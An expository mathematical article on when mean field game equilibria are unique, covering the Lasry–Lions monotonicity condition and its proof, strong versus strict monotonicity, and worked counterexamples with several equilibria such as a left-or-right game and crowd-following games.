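# Uniqueness of mean field game equilibria: monotonicity conditions, counterexamples and epidemic models

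## What a mean field equilibrium is and what uniqueness means

A mean field game is a model of strategic behaviour in a very large population. Each player is too small to affect anyone else and responds only to the distribution of all the others' states or actions. The name comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the separate forces that many particles exert on one particle. For example, a pedestrian may choose her path to avoid the places she expects to be crowded, but her own path makes no difference to the crowding.

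In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Guo and Laurière (2026) retell one of the earliest examples, which is about when a meeting starts. The organisers announce a time, but the meeting begins only when a certain share of the participants has arrived. Each participant dislikes both being late and waiting, so each picks an arrival time based on a guess about the true start. The arrivals then determine the true start. If everyone shares the same guess and it turns out to be right, nobody has a reason to change plans, and the population is in equilibrium. Uniqueness means that only one such guess can come true.

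Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the mathematical framework in papers published in 2006 and 2007. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed the same idea independently and published their main papers in 2006. They wanted approximate equilibria for large games and called their principle Nash certainty equivalence. Economists, including Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal in 1988, had already studied dynamic games with a continuum of anonymous players.

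A model with several equilibria yields no prediction unless it also explains how players settle on one. Multiple equilibria also make it hard to compare two policies, because a change in the outcome may come mostly from a switch between equilibria rather than from the policy. They cause problems for numerical work too. *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian* (Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo, 2026) cites both predictability and the convergence of approximation schemes as reasons to want uniqueness.

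### One player facing a given crowd

A player at position X(t) chooses a velocity a(t) at each time t from 0 to the time horizon T. Small random shocks also move her, so that dX = a dt + σ dW, where W is a Brownian motion (the standard model of continuous random movement) and σ sets the strength of the shocks. These shocks are independent across players and are called individual noise. The distribution of all players' positions at time t is m(t), and the whole path of m(t) from 0 to T is called the population flow.

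The player pays L(a) for effort, a running cost F(x, m(t)) that depends on where she is and where the others are, and a terminal cost G(x, m(T)). She minimises the expected total

E [ ∫₀ᵀ ( L(a(t)) + F(X(t), m(t)) ) dt + G(X(T), m(T)) ].

A player takes the population flow as given, so she faces an ordinary optimal control problem. Its value function u(t,x) is the lowest expected cost she can achieve from time t onward, starting at position x.

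An equation for u follows from looking a short time h ahead. During that time she pays (L(a) + F)h and lands somewhere nearby, so u(t,x) equals the smallest possible sum of this payment and the expected value of u at the landing point. For small h the velocity changes u by a·∇u per unit of time, the noise changes it by ½σ²Δu on average, and the passing of time changes it by ∂ₜu. Collecting the terms gives the backward equation:

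−∂ₜu + H(∇u) = ½σ²Δu + F(x, m(t)), with u(T,x) = G(x, m(T)).

Here H is the Hamiltonian, H(p) = maxₐ ( −p·a − L(a) ). The player's best velocity is the a that attains this maximum at p = ∇u, which is −H′(∇u). If the cost of effort is L(a) = ½|a|², then H(p) = ½|p|² and the best velocity is −∇u, so the player moves downhill on the value function, faster where it is steeper.

All players solve the same problem, so all of them move with this velocity. The population flow then obeys the forward equation:

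∂ₜm − div( m H′(∇u) ) = ½σ²Δm, with m(0) = m₀.

The divergence term moves the population along the chosen velocity, and ½σ²Δm spreads it out through individual noise. In *An introduction to monotonicity methods in mean-field games*, Ferreira, Gomes and Tada (2025) use the same two steps to derive a stationary version in which players leave at random times and newcomers replace them.

The backward equation depends on the population through F and G, and the forward equation depends on the value function through H′(∇u). In this model, the Hamiltonian with the population cost included is separable, because H(∇u) and F(x, m) are separate terms. Many uniqueness proofs depend on this separability.

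### The same game with finitely many states

Much of the theory is easier to follow when a player occupies one of d states and jumps between them. In the model of Cecchin and colleagues she chooses the rate a_y at which she jumps from her state x to each other state y, and pays ½ Σ a_y² for doing so. Write [z]₋ for max(−z, 0). Her best rate is [u(t,y) − u(t,x)]₋, which is the saving from being in y if there is one, and zero otherwise. The coupled system becomes

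−∂ₜu(t,x) + ½ Σ_{y≠x} ( [u(t,y) − u(t,x)]₋ )² = f(x, m(t)), with u(T,x) = g(x, m(T)),

∂ₜm(t,x) = Σ_{y≠x} ( m(t,y) [u(t,x) − u(t,y)]₋ − m(t,x) [u(t,y) − u(t,x)]₋ ), with m(0) = m₀.

The second line is the flow of players into x minus the flow out of it. Cecchin and colleagues also add a jump rate b(x, m) that depends on the population and that the player does not control. This term removes the separable form.

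These are ordinary differential equations, which have exactly one solution if they are smooth and every unknown has an initial value. That uniqueness theorem does not apply here, because some of the unknowns have terminal values instead, as *Mean field limit of a continuous time finite state game* (2010) notes for a game with two states. One has to guess u at time 0, run both equations forward, and check whether u arrives at the required terminal cost, and several guesses can succeed.

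### Equilibrium as a fixed point

Given an expected population flow, the backward equation determines the value function and hence the optimal strategy, and the forward equation determines the flow that results when everyone uses that strategy. The best-response map sends the expected flow to the resulting one. A mean field equilibrium is a strategy together with a population flow such that the strategy is optimal given the flow, and the flow results when everyone uses the strategy. Equivalently, the flow is a fixed point of the best-response map. This is the large-population form of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone. Guo and Laurière show that when a player's transitions do not depend on the population and rewards vary continuously with it, an equilibrium strategy is nearly optimal for each player in a finite game with enough players, at least among strategies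 that use only the time and the player's own state.

Existence is easier to prove than uniqueness. Suppose the flow can be described by one number p between 0 and 1, the share of players who choose some action, and let f(p) be the share that results when everyone expects p. An equilibrium is a p for which f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one exists, because f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any finite number of dimensions, and Schauder's theorem extends it to the infinite-dimensional spaces needed for population flows in continuous time.

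Schauder's theorem requires a continuous map that sends a closed convex set into itself and has relatively compact range, meaning that every sequence of responses has a convergent subsequence. *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games* (2012) constructs such a set for players with individual noise. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) obtains compactness by bounding the speed of all population flows by the same constant and limiting how far they spread.

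When several strategies are equally good, the best response is a set, and Kakutani's theorem applies as long as that set is convex. It is convex because players may randomise, and a mixture of two optimal outcomes is also optimal. With finitely many states and actions, Guo and Laurière use the theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists, assuming only that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the population.

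These hypotheses don't limit the number of fixed points. For example, the map f(p) = p is continuous, and every point is fixed. The number depends on the shape of the curve, as a small example of Guo and Laurière shows. Players choose between two actions with equal baseline rewards, and p is the share who choose action 1. Each action loses reward equal to β times the share who choose it under congestion, and gains that amount under herding. Players follow a smoothed response rule, choosing the better action more often as its advantage grows relative to a parameter τ. For β = 4τ, the response curve is f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(4(2p − 1))) under congestion and f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(−4(2p − 1))) under herding.

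| Expected share p | Response under congestion | Response under herding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The congestion curve falls while the diagonal rises, so they cross once, at one half. The herding curve starts above the diagonal, is below it at 0.25, is above it at 0.75 and ends below it, so they cross three times, at 0.5 and near 0.02 and 0.98. The outer two crossings exist exactly when the curve is steeper than the diagonal at the middle one, which here means β > 2τ.

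Simple iteration can fail to find an equilibrium even when it is unique. In the congestion game, the response curve has slope −2 at the only equilibrium, and repeatedly replacing the expected share with the response ends in alternation between about 0.02 and 0.98. Averaging the old expectation and the new response equally at each step makes the iteration converge. In the herding game, no amount of averaging makes the middle equilibrium attract nearby guesses. Uniqueness leaves an algorithm only one equilibrium to find, but convergence must be proved separately.

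### A unique value function, flow or strategy

Uniqueness can refer to the value function, the population flow or the strategy, and these are different claims. A strategy generates a flow through the forward equation, and a flow determines the value function u, which is the lowest cost achievable given that flow. So a unique equilibrium strategy gives a unique flow (provided each strategy generates only one), and a unique flow gives a unique value function. Neither converse holds in general.

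In *On monotonicity conditions for mean field games*, Graber and Mészáros (2022) construct a game in which the equilibrium value function is unique but the population flow is not. Players move without noise, moving at velocity a costs ½|a|² per unit time, and a player who finishes at x at time T also pays φ(x) times the population's average of φ at that time. Suppose φ(x) = 1/(1 + x²), everyone starts at 0, and T = 4. If the average of φ is ½, a player who ends at y pays at least y²/8 + ½/(1 + y²) in total, which is smallest at y = 1 and y = −1. Since φ is ½ at both points, there is an equilibrium in which everyone goes right, one in which everyone goes left, and one for every split between the two. The value function is the same in all of them because a player's costs depend on the others only through the average of φ. The game satisfies a strong version of Lasry–Lions monotonicity, the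 best-known uniqueness condition, but the flow is still not unique because going left and going right cost a player starting at 0 the same.

The flow does not always determine the strategy. The uniqueness theorem of Guo and Laurière gives a single flow of states and actions, but a single strategy only if the best response to that flow is also unique. Strategies can still differ at states that no player reaches, because what a player would do there changes neither the flow nor anyone's expected reward. Empty regions cause a similar problem in continuous space. When Ferreira and colleagues compare two solutions of their stationary model, the difference between the strategies is multiplied by the density of players, so the comparison gives no information about the strategies where the density is zero. They avoid this problem by assuming that newcomers enter at every point, which keeps the density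 positive.

For most purposes it makes sense to count equilibria by their flows, since the flow is what an observer of the population would see. Bardi and Fischer (2017) adopt this convention in *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games*, calling two solutions equivalent if their flows coincide.

### Every horizon or only short ones

Uniqueness results also differ in scope. Uniqueness is unconditional if it holds for every time horizon and every initial distribution. Graber and Mészáros, who use the term, also don't rely on individual noise, which can smooth out ties like the one between left and right.

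Uniqueness is much easier to prove for short horizons. In a short game players have little time to move, so a change in the expected flow changes the resulting flow by less than the original change. The best-response map is then a contraction, which brings any two points closer together and so cannot have two fixed points. Bardi and Fischer prove a short-horizon theorem by direct estimates, assuming a smooth Hamiltonian but not that players are averse to crowds. The permitted horizon depends on the costs, the Hamiltonian and the peak of the initial density. They also find the exact limit for one game, in which players move at a speed a of at most 1, with an effort cost of c₀a², and gain by finishing on the same side of the origin as the population's average. For T < 2c₀ there is one equilibrium from every starting distribution, and for longer horizons there can be three.

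General contraction bounds deteriorate quickly as the game gets longer. In the discrete-time theorem of Guo and Laurière, the sensitivity of the best response to the flow, multiplied by a constant that grows with the horizon, must stay below 1. With two states, two actions, T = 10 and transitions that do not depend on the population, that constant is 1,398,101. The theorem then covers only games in which the population hardly influences anyone's choice, and in finite games the best response rarely varies smoothly anyway. A result for all horizons has to use the structure of the costs or of the response. Graber and Mészáros regard monotonicity as practically the only generic tool for this, and the open question is which quantity should be monotone. Lasry and Lions's original condition is that a state becomes relatively more costly when more players are in it.

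## The Lasry–Lions condition and its proof

In symbols, the running cost F satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition if, for every pair of distributions m₁ and m₂,

∫ ( F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂) ) d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≥ 0.

The terminal cost G satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition if the same inequality holds with G in place of F. The integral adds up, over all places, the change in cost from m₂ to m₁, with positive weight where m₁ has more players than m₂ and negative weight where it has fewer.

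Suppose m₁ is the distribution m₂ after a small share ε of the players has moved from place B to place A. The integral is then ε times the change in cost at A minus ε times the change in cost at B. The condition therefore requires the change at A to be at least as large as the change at B, though both costs may rise or both may fall. This is why the condition is usually interpreted as aversion to crowds.

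### Which costs satisfy it

The simplest case is local congestion, where F(x, m) = f(m(x)) depends only on the density of players at x. If f is increasing, f(m₁(x)) − f(m₂(x)) and m₁(x) − m₂(x) have the same sign, so their product is never negative. For f(r) = r, the integral is ∫ (m₁ − m₂)² dx. *Uniqueness and non-uniqueness in Mean-Field Games systems of PDEs* (Bardi, 2017) uses local congestion as its standard example of a cost that increases with the density.

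Local costs make sense only when the population has a density, which rules out a crowd concentrated at a single point. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) gives an alternative in which the cost varies continuously in space. One can think of each player as a source of heat in a region whose boundary stays at temperature zero, and of the cost at x as the temperature there. If w is the difference between the temperatures that m₁ and m₂ produce, the integral in the condition equals ∫ |∇w|² dx, which is positive unless m₁ = m₂.

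Now let the cost depend on the population's mean position M(m), with F(x, m) = βxM(m) on the line. The difference in cost at x is βx(M(m₁) − M(m₂)), and integrating x against m₁ − m₂ gives the difference of means again. The result is

β ( M(m₁) − M(m₂) )²,

so the condition holds exactly when β ≥ 0. For positive β a player pays for being on the same side of the origin as the average player, and gains by being on the other side.

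This calculation works because the same function, x, appears in the player's own cost and in the population average. Graber and Mészáros note that every cost of the form φ(x)∫φ dm satisfies the condition, because the integral is the square of ∫φ d(m₁ − m₂). With two different increasing functions, the condition can fail. For example, the cost x³M(m) also penalises being on the same side as the average. Suppose m₁ puts 40% of the players at 2 and the rest at 0, and m₂ puts everyone at 1. The means are 0.8 and 1, while the averages of x³ are 3.2 and 1, so the integral is (0.8 − 1)(3.2 − 1) = −0.44, which violates the condition.

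If the cost does not depend on the population, the integral is zero and the condition holds trivially. Bardi and Fischer point out that a term f(m) that is the same at every x also contributes nothing, since m₁ and m₂ both have total mass one. Crowding can therefore greatly raise or lower everyone's cost without affecting the condition, provided the change is the same at every position and so gives nobody a reason to move.

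These examples differ in when the integral can be zero, which matters for uniqueness. The condition holds strictly if the integral is zero only when m₁ = m₂. It holds strongly if the integral is zero only when F(·, m₁) and F(·, m₂) are the same function. Local congestion with increasing f is strictly monotone among distributions with densities. The cost βxM(m) with β > 0 is strongly but not strictly monotone, because two different populations can have the same mean. Graber and Mészáros (2023), in the published version of their paper, stress that even a cost of zero is strongly monotone under this definition.

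### The argument in a one-shot game

A game without time already contains the main idea. Suppose each player picks a point x once and pays F(x, m), where m is the distribution of everyone's choices. In equilibrium all players are at points of lowest cost, so no other distribution of choices has a lower average cost against m. If m₁ and m₂ are both equilibria, then

∫ F(x, m₁) dm₁ ≤ ∫ F(x, m₁) dm₂ and ∫ F(x, m₂) dm₂ ≤ ∫ F(x, m₂) dm₁.

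In other words, players in the first equilibrium would not gain by copying the choices made in the second, and vice versa. Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

∫ ( F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂) ) d(m₁ − m₂)(x) ≤ 0.

Under the strict condition, this is possible only if m₁ = m₂. Cardaliaguet gives this proof and calls the strict condition a very strong assumption.

### The proof in continuous time

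In the full game, a player's choice now affects her position later, and the argument has to account for that. Let (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂) be two solutions of the backward and forward equations with the same initial distribution m₀. Write p₁ = ∇u₁ and p₂ = ∇u₂. The proof follows one number over time,

Φ(t) = ∫ (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx.

Subtracting one backward equation from the other gives

∂ₜ(u₁ − u₂) = H(p₁) − H(p₂) − ½σ²Δ(u₁ − u₂) − ( F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂) ),

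and subtracting the forward equations gives

∂ₜ(m₁ − m₂) = div( m₁H′(p₁) − m₂H′(p₂) ) + ½σ²Δ(m₁ − m₂).

By the product rule, Φ′(t) is the integral of the first line times (m₁ − m₂) plus the integral of the second line times (u₁ − u₂). Integrating by parts twice shows that the two noise terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel. Integrating the divergence term by parts once turns it into −∫ (m₁H′(p₁) − m₂H′(p₂))·(p₁ − p₂) dx. Sorting what is left gives Φ′(t) = −A(t) − B(t), where

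A = ∫ ( F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂) )(m₁ − m₂) dx,

B = ∫ m₁ [ H(p₂) − H(p₁) − H′(p₁)·(p₂ − p₁) ] dx + ∫ m₂ [ H(p₁) − H(p₂) − H′(p₂)·(p₁ − p₂) ] dx.

The Lasry–Lions condition on F makes A non-negative. In B, each square bracket is the height of the graph of H above one of its tangents, which is never negative because H is convex. The function H(p) = maxₐ ( −p·a − L(a) ) is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are affine in p. For H(p) = ½|p|², both brackets equal ½|p₁ − p₂|², and B is ½∫ (m₁ + m₂)|p₁ − p₂|² dx.

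In the game, B is the average rate at which players from each equilibrium would lose by using their strategy in the other one. A player who uses the velocity a when the value function has gradient p loses L(a) + p·a + H(p) per unit of time compared with playing optimally. If a player surrounded by population 2 uses the velocity that is optimal for population 1, the first bracket is her rate of loss. The proof is therefore the one-shot argument with the losses spread over time.

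The two ends of the time interval finish the calculation. Both populations start from m₀, so Φ(0) = 0. At time T the value functions equal the terminal costs, so

Φ(T) = ∫ ( G(x, m₁(T)) − G(x, m₂(T)) )(m₁(T) − m₂(T)) dx ≥ 0

by the condition on G. But Φ never increases, because its derivative is −A − B. Integrating from 0 to T gives

Φ(T) + ∫₀ᵀ A dt + ∫₀ᵀ B dt = 0,

and since none of the three terms can be negative, all of them are zero. The length of the game does not matter, and neither does the initial distribution, as long as the two solutions share it.

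### Where strictness comes in

The inequalities above could all be equalities, so the proof has not yet shown that the two solutions coincide. There are several ways to finish it.

If F is strictly monotone, A = 0 implies that m₁ = m₂ at almost every time, and by continuity at every time. The value functions then solve the same backward equation with the same costs, so they are also equal.

If H is strictly convex, B = 0 implies that p₁ = p₂ wherever either population has players. Both populations then move with the same velocity there, so m₁ and m₂ solve the same forward equation with the same initial condition. If that equation has only one solution, then m₁ = m₂, and the value functions agree as before. The costs need to satisfy only the weak inequality, which holds, for example, when they do not depend on the population.

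Suppose instead that both costs are strongly monotone. Since the cost terms in the identity are zero, the costs are the same in both equilibria, so u₁ = u₂. The velocities are then equal too, and the flows agree if the forward equation has only one solution for that velocity. Bardi and Fischer finish their proof this way for costs that depend on the population only through its mean. They require the integral for F to be positive whenever the means differ, so the means must be equal at every time. It follows that the value functions are equal, and then that the flows are equal.

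According to Graber and Mészáros, when players face individual noise, there is one equilibrium under the Lasry–Lions condition if either the costs are strongly monotone or the Hamiltonian is strongly convex. Effort costs such as ½|a|² give a strongly convex Hamiltonian, so with noise the crowd costs often need not be strictly monotone.

### Where smoothness and separability come in

We can differentiate Φ and integrate by parts only if u and m have the necessary derivatives, or are at least regular enough for the products to make sense. On the whole line, the terms at infinity must also vanish. Bardi and Fischer handle this by multiplying by a function that equals one on a large interval and zero far outside it, then letting the interval grow. For this they assume that the derivatives of the difference of the value functions grow at most linearly in x.

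The proof does not always require fully smooth solutions. *Weak and renormalized solutions to a hypoelliptic Mean Field Games system* (2021) studies players whose velocity is subject to noise, which affects their position only indirectly. The solutions are weak, but u and m are both square-integrable at each time, which justifies multiplying one equation by the other's unknown. The proof then splits the result into the same three non-negative terms.

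In *Obstacle Mean-Field Game Problem* (2014), the value function of a stationary game must stay below a fixed bound, and some of the equations become inequalities where it reaches the bound. The paper's proof integrates only over the region where u₁ > u₂. No boundary terms appear because u₁ = u₂ on the edge of that region. Convexity and an increasing crowd cost again determine the signs.

The difficulty is more serious without noise, because value functions commonly develop kinks. *Extended deterministic mean-field games* (2013) adapts the monotonicity argument to players described by random variables, but the proof covers only classical solutions, which have all the derivatives that appear in the equations. The paper suggests that the proof may extend to less regular value functions if the players' positions have a density.

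Separability enters when the terms of Φ′ are sorted into A and B. The Hamiltonian is the same function H in both equilibria, so every difference in the crowd's effect on costs goes into A, and B compares H only with its own tangents. If the cost of effort depends on the crowd, as when walking quickly is harder in a dense street, the two equilibria have different Hamiltonians and this sorting is no longer possible. One can then impose a sign condition on the whole expression. For a Hamiltonian H(p, m) that includes the local crowd cost, the condition is

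( H(p₂, m₂) − H(p₁, m₁) )(m₁ − m₂) + ( m₁HₚH(1) − m₂HₚH(2) )·(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0,

where HₚH(i) denotes the derivative of H with respect to p, taken at (pᵢ, mᵢ). *A Monotone–Operator Proof of Existence and Uniqueness* (2025) checks this for H(p, m) = |p|² − m in a stationary game. The cross terms cancel and leave (m₁ − m₂)² + (m₁ + m₂)|p₁ − p₂|², a congestion part and an effort part that are both non-negative. In that example the Hamiltonian is still separable, but the inequality makes sense when it is not.

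Ferreira and colleagues recount that researchers first used monotonicity to prove that solutions are unique, and later to build numerical methods and to construct weak solutions under mild assumptions.

### The discrete-time version

With finitely many states, actions and time steps, the one-shot argument extends directly and needs no derivatives. Guo and Laurière work with rewards, so the sign of the inequality flips. Let ν(s, a) be the share of players who are in state s and choose action a, and let r_t(s, a, ν) be the reward at time t. Their version of the Lasry–Lions condition has two parts. The probabilities of moving between states must not depend on the population, and for every two distinct distributions ν and ν′ and every time t,

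Σ ( r_t(s, a, ν) − r_t(s, a, ν′) )( ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a) ) < 0,

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

Congestion is again the basic example. Let r_t(s, a, ν) = r⁰_t(s, a) − λν(s, a), where r⁰_t is a baseline reward and λ > 0. An action then becomes less rewarding as more players in the same state choose it. The baseline cancels, so the sum is −λ Σ (ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a))², which is negative whenever the distributions differ.

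For the proof, let (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) be two equilibria, each consisting of a strategy and the flow it generates. Write J(π; ν) for the expected total reward of a player who uses π while the population follows ν. Neither strategy can be improved in its own surroundings, so

J(π; ν) − J(π′; ν) ≥ 0 and J(π′; ν′) − J(π; ν′) ≥ 0.

Consider J(π′; ν), the reward of a player who brings the strategy of the second equilibrium into the first. Since the population has no influence on her transitions, her chance of being in each state and taking each action is still given by ν′. Her expected reward is therefore the sum of r_t(s, a, ν_t) ν′_t(s, a) over all times, states and actions. The same reasoning gives J(π; ν′). Adding the two inequalities then yields

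Σ ( r_t(s, a, ν_t) − r_t(s, a, ν′_t) )( ν_t(s, a) − ν′_t(s, a) ) ≥ 0,

with the sum also running over time. If the flows differed at any time, monotonicity would make this sum negative, so they must be the same.

If transitions depended on the population, the player who uses π′ in the first equilibrium would produce a flow different from both ν and ν′. The four terms would then no longer combine, so games with such transitions need other arguments.

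Monotonicity in states and actions together is a strong requirement. Suppose the penalty depends only on the share μ(s) of players in state s, so that the reward is r⁰_t(s, a) − λμ(s). The sum becomes −λ Σ (μ(s) − μ′(s))², which is zero for two populations that have the same share of players in each state but choose different actions. The same proof then shows that the flow of states is unique, but the actions may differ.

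### Several equilibria under strong monotonicity

When there is no noise, the difference between strong and strict monotonicity matters for uniqueness. Graber and Mészáros show this with the terminal cost φ(x)∫φ dm and effort cost ½v², where φ is positive, bounded, symmetric about the players' common starting point, and lower at some other point than at the starting point. For a suitable horizon, there is an equilibrium in which everyone goes to a point on one side, and another in which everyone goes to its mirror image. The left-or-right game from the discussion of unique values and unique flows above is an example, and one can find all of its equilibria by hand.

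There, everyone starts at 0, T = 4 and φ(x) = 1/(1 + x²). Without noise, the cheapest way to reach a point y is to travel at constant velocity y/4, which costs y²/8 in total. Suppose players expect the final average of φ to be s. A player who ends at y then pays

y²/8 + s/(1 + y²).

With z = y², the derivative of the cost with respect to z is 1/8 − s/(1 + z)². If s is at most 1/8, the derivative is never negative, so everyone stays at 0. The average would then be φ(0) = 1, which contradicts the expectation s. If s is greater than 1/8, the cost is lowest at 1 + z = √(8s), where φ equals 1/√(8s). The expectation is correct only if s = 1/√(8s), which gives s³ = 1/8, so s = ½ and z = 1.

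Every player must therefore finish at 1 or −1. Any split between the two points works, so the equilibria are exactly the flows with a share θ at t/4 and a share 1 − θ at −t/4, for θ between 0 and 1. The population's final mean is 2θ − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Their common value function is

u(t, x) = min over y of [ (y − x)²/(2(4 − t)) + ½/(1 + y²) ] for t < 4.

At the start, a player at 0 expects to pay 1/8 for effort and 1/4 at the end, 3/8 in total.

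The terminal cost is strongly but not strictly monotone, because different distributions can have the same average of φ. If it were strictly monotone, at least the final distribution would be unique, by the same comparison of two equilibria as in the one-shot game.

In this game, the uniqueness proof establishes u₁ = u₂ but fails at the forward equation. The initial value function has slope −¼ just to the right of 0 and ¼ just to the left, so the optimal velocities are ¼ and −¼ respectively. The whole population starts at 0, where the value function has a kink and therefore no gradient. A player there can leave in either direction and follow the optimal velocity from then on, so the same value function is compatible with many flows.

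The Hamiltonian in this example, ½|p|², is strictly convex, but that does not ensure uniqueness either. Strict convexity guarantees one best velocity for each gradient, but the kink has two one-sided gradients and therefore two best velocities. Graber and Mészáros also give an example in which only the running cost depends on the population, so the problem can arise even when the terminal cost does not depend on it.

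### What restores uniqueness

Individual noise smooths the value function before the end of the game. In the game above, a player at 0 would then have a single best velocity, which is zero if the costs are symmetric. Random shocks push some players to the right and others to the left, and each then heads further in that direction. The common velocity now determines the flow, so the last step of the proof works and there is only one equilibrium. It must be symmetric, since the mirror image of any equilibrium is also an equilibrium. As the noise weakens, this equilibrium approaches the one in which half the players go each way.

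The Hamiltonian must also be smooth. Suppose players can move at any speed up to b and all costs are zero. Then the value function is zero, every permitted velocity is optimal, and every permitted way of moving is an equilibrium, with or without noise. Here H(p) = b|p| has a corner at p = 0, and the value function's gradient is zero everywhere.

A spread-out initial population can give uniqueness even without noise. If the players' starting positions have a density around 0, only those exactly at 0 are indifferent, and they make up a zero fraction of the population. Graber and Mészáros cite a theorem for games without noise that gives uniqueness when the density stays bounded throughout the game. The theorem doesn't apply to their counterexamples because all the players start at one point.

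The remaining remedy is to ensure that each player has only one optimal path. Strong monotonicity makes the costs the same in all equilibria, and if those costs determine every player's path, they also determine the flow. In the left-or-right game, they do when the horizon T is short. Travel from x to y costs (y − x)²/(2T), whose second derivative in y is 1/T. Since φ″ is at least −2 and s is at most 1, the second derivative of sφ is at least −2. For T < ½ the total cost is therefore strictly convex in y, so each player has one best endpoint and the equilibrium is unique from every initial distribution. For T > ½, repeating the calculation above with everyone starting at 0 gives the endpoints ±√((2T)^(1/3) − 1), and any split between them is an equilibrium.

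A convex terminal cost gives unique optimal paths for every horizon. Graber and Mészáros prove a partial converse for quadratic effort costs. If the terminal cost is continuous, bounded below, grows more slowly than quadratically and is not convex, then for all sufficiently long horizons some starting point has at least two best endpoints. Displacement monotonicity, a different uniqueness condition, prevents such ties because it implies that the terminal cost is convex in the player's position.

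Ties do not always lead to several equilibria, however. Graber and Mészáros construct a game with terminal cost φ(x)∫ψ dm, where φ has slope 2 between 0 and 1 and slope 1 elsewhere, and ψ is continuous and strictly increasing. If the expected average of ψ is s > 0, a player who starts at 1 + 3sT/2 is indifferent between finishing at 1 + sT/2 and at 1 − sT/2. The equilibrium is unique even if many players start at this point. Since ψ is larger at the right-hand endpoint, the average rises as more players finish there, and only one split produces the expected average.

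## Games with several equilibria when players follow the crowd

In the left-or-right game of Graber and Mészáros, the different equilibria came from a tie between two routes, which individual noise would break. When players want to be where the others are, a game can have several equilibria even with such noise, and even if every player has exactly one best strategy in each equilibrium. Bardi and Fischer construct a class of these games.

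### Guessing an equilibrium and checking it

Players move on the line with individual noise, and each can choose any velocity between −1 and 1 at no cost. Let M(m) be the mean of the population distribution m. The main assumption is that the running cost F and the terminal cost G never increase as a player moves right when M(m) > 0, or left when M(m) < 0. At least one of them must also vary with x whenever the mean is not zero. The simplest example is the terminal cost −xM(m). The population can start from any bounded density with mean 0.

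Suppose everyone moves right at full speed. The mean at time t is then t, so from the start onward costs fall to the right. To check that moving right is optimal, let w = ∂ₓu be the slope of the value function. If σ is constant, differentiating the backward equation with the velocity fixed at 1 gives

−∂ₜw − ∂ₓw = ½σ²∂ₓₓw + ∂ₓF(x, m(t)), with w(T,x) = ∂ₓG(x, m(T)).

This makes w(t,x) the expected total of the cost slopes along the path of a player moving right from x. None of these slopes is positive, and the noise can carry her to any part of the line, so she has some chance of meeting a negative one. Hence w < 0 at every point before time T. The value function therefore decreases to the right, and her best choice is to move right at full speed, which confirms the guess.

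The same argument with left and right exchanged gives an equilibrium in which everyone moves left. Both equilibria have smooth value functions, and both exist for every time horizon.

Bardi and Fischer also give a probabilistic proof. They compare a player who moves right at full speed with a second player who starts at the same point, receives the same shocks and uses another strategy. The second player is never to the right of the first, and cost decreases to the right, so the second player's cost is at least as high. This argument needs no derivatives and still works when the noise is zero.

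It also allows the costs to depend on summaries of the population other than the mean, such as the average of tanh(x), which limits the influence of players far from the origin. Moving at full speed must then raise this average despite the noise, which it does if σ² ≤ 1.

Free movement makes the Hamiltonian H(p) = |p|, which has a corner at zero, but several equilibria can also exist when the Hamiltonian is smooth. Suppose it equals |p| only where |p| ≥ δ, so that players move at full speed when the value function's slope is at least δ in absolute value. Let the terminal cost be −βxM(m) with β > 0. If all players move right at full speed throughout the game, the final mean is T and the value function has slope −βT. Moving right is therefore still an equilibrium if T ≥ δ/β.

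### Counting the equilibria of one game

The game with the critical horizon 2c₀ is simple enough to solve completely. Each player chooses velocities a between −1 and 1 to minimize the integral of c₀a² over time plus a final term −M·x, where x is the player's final position and M is the population's final mean.

The terminal cost is linear in x and the noise has mean zero, so the noise doesn't affect expected cost. A player who starts at x and expects the final mean M pays on average

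−Mx + E ∫₀ᵀ ( c₀a² − Ma ) dt.

She can minimise the integrand separately at each moment. The best velocity is M/(2c₀) if |M| ≤ 2c₀, and otherwise full speed in the direction of M. It is the same for every player at every time, wherever she is. If the population starts with mean M₀, its final mean is therefore M₀ plus T times this velocity, and the expectation is correct exactly when

M − T · sgn(M) · min( |M|/(2c₀), 1 ) = M₀.

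Each solution M gives one equilibrium. The left-hand side has slope 1 − T/(2c₀) for M between −2c₀ and 2c₀, and slope 1 elsewhere.

For T < 2c₀, both slopes are positive, so the left-hand side takes every value exactly once and the game has one equilibrium from any starting mean. The best-response map also stops being a contraction at T = 2c₀.

For T = 2c₀, the middle part is flat. If the starting mean M₀ is 0, every M between −2c₀ and 2c₀ is a solution, so there are infinitely many equilibria. For any other starting mean, there is only one.

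For T > 2c₀, the left-hand side rises to T − 2c₀, falls to −(T − 2c₀) and then rises again. There are three equilibria if |M₀| < T − 2c₀ and two if |M₀| = T − 2c₀. If |M₀| is larger, there is only one, in which the population moves further to the side where it started.

In equilibrium, the average cost over all players is c₀a²T − M². For c₀ = 1 and T = 3, the equilibria are as follows.

| Starting mean | Final mean M | Velocity | Average cost |
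|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −9.25 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −3.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −13 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −22 |

When the population starts at mean 0.5, there are still two equilibria in which it crosses to the left. In the slower one, raising the starting mean from 0 to 0.5 moves the final mean from 0 to −1. A model builder who followed this equilibrium while varying the starting mean would conclude that starting people further to the right makes them end up further to the left.

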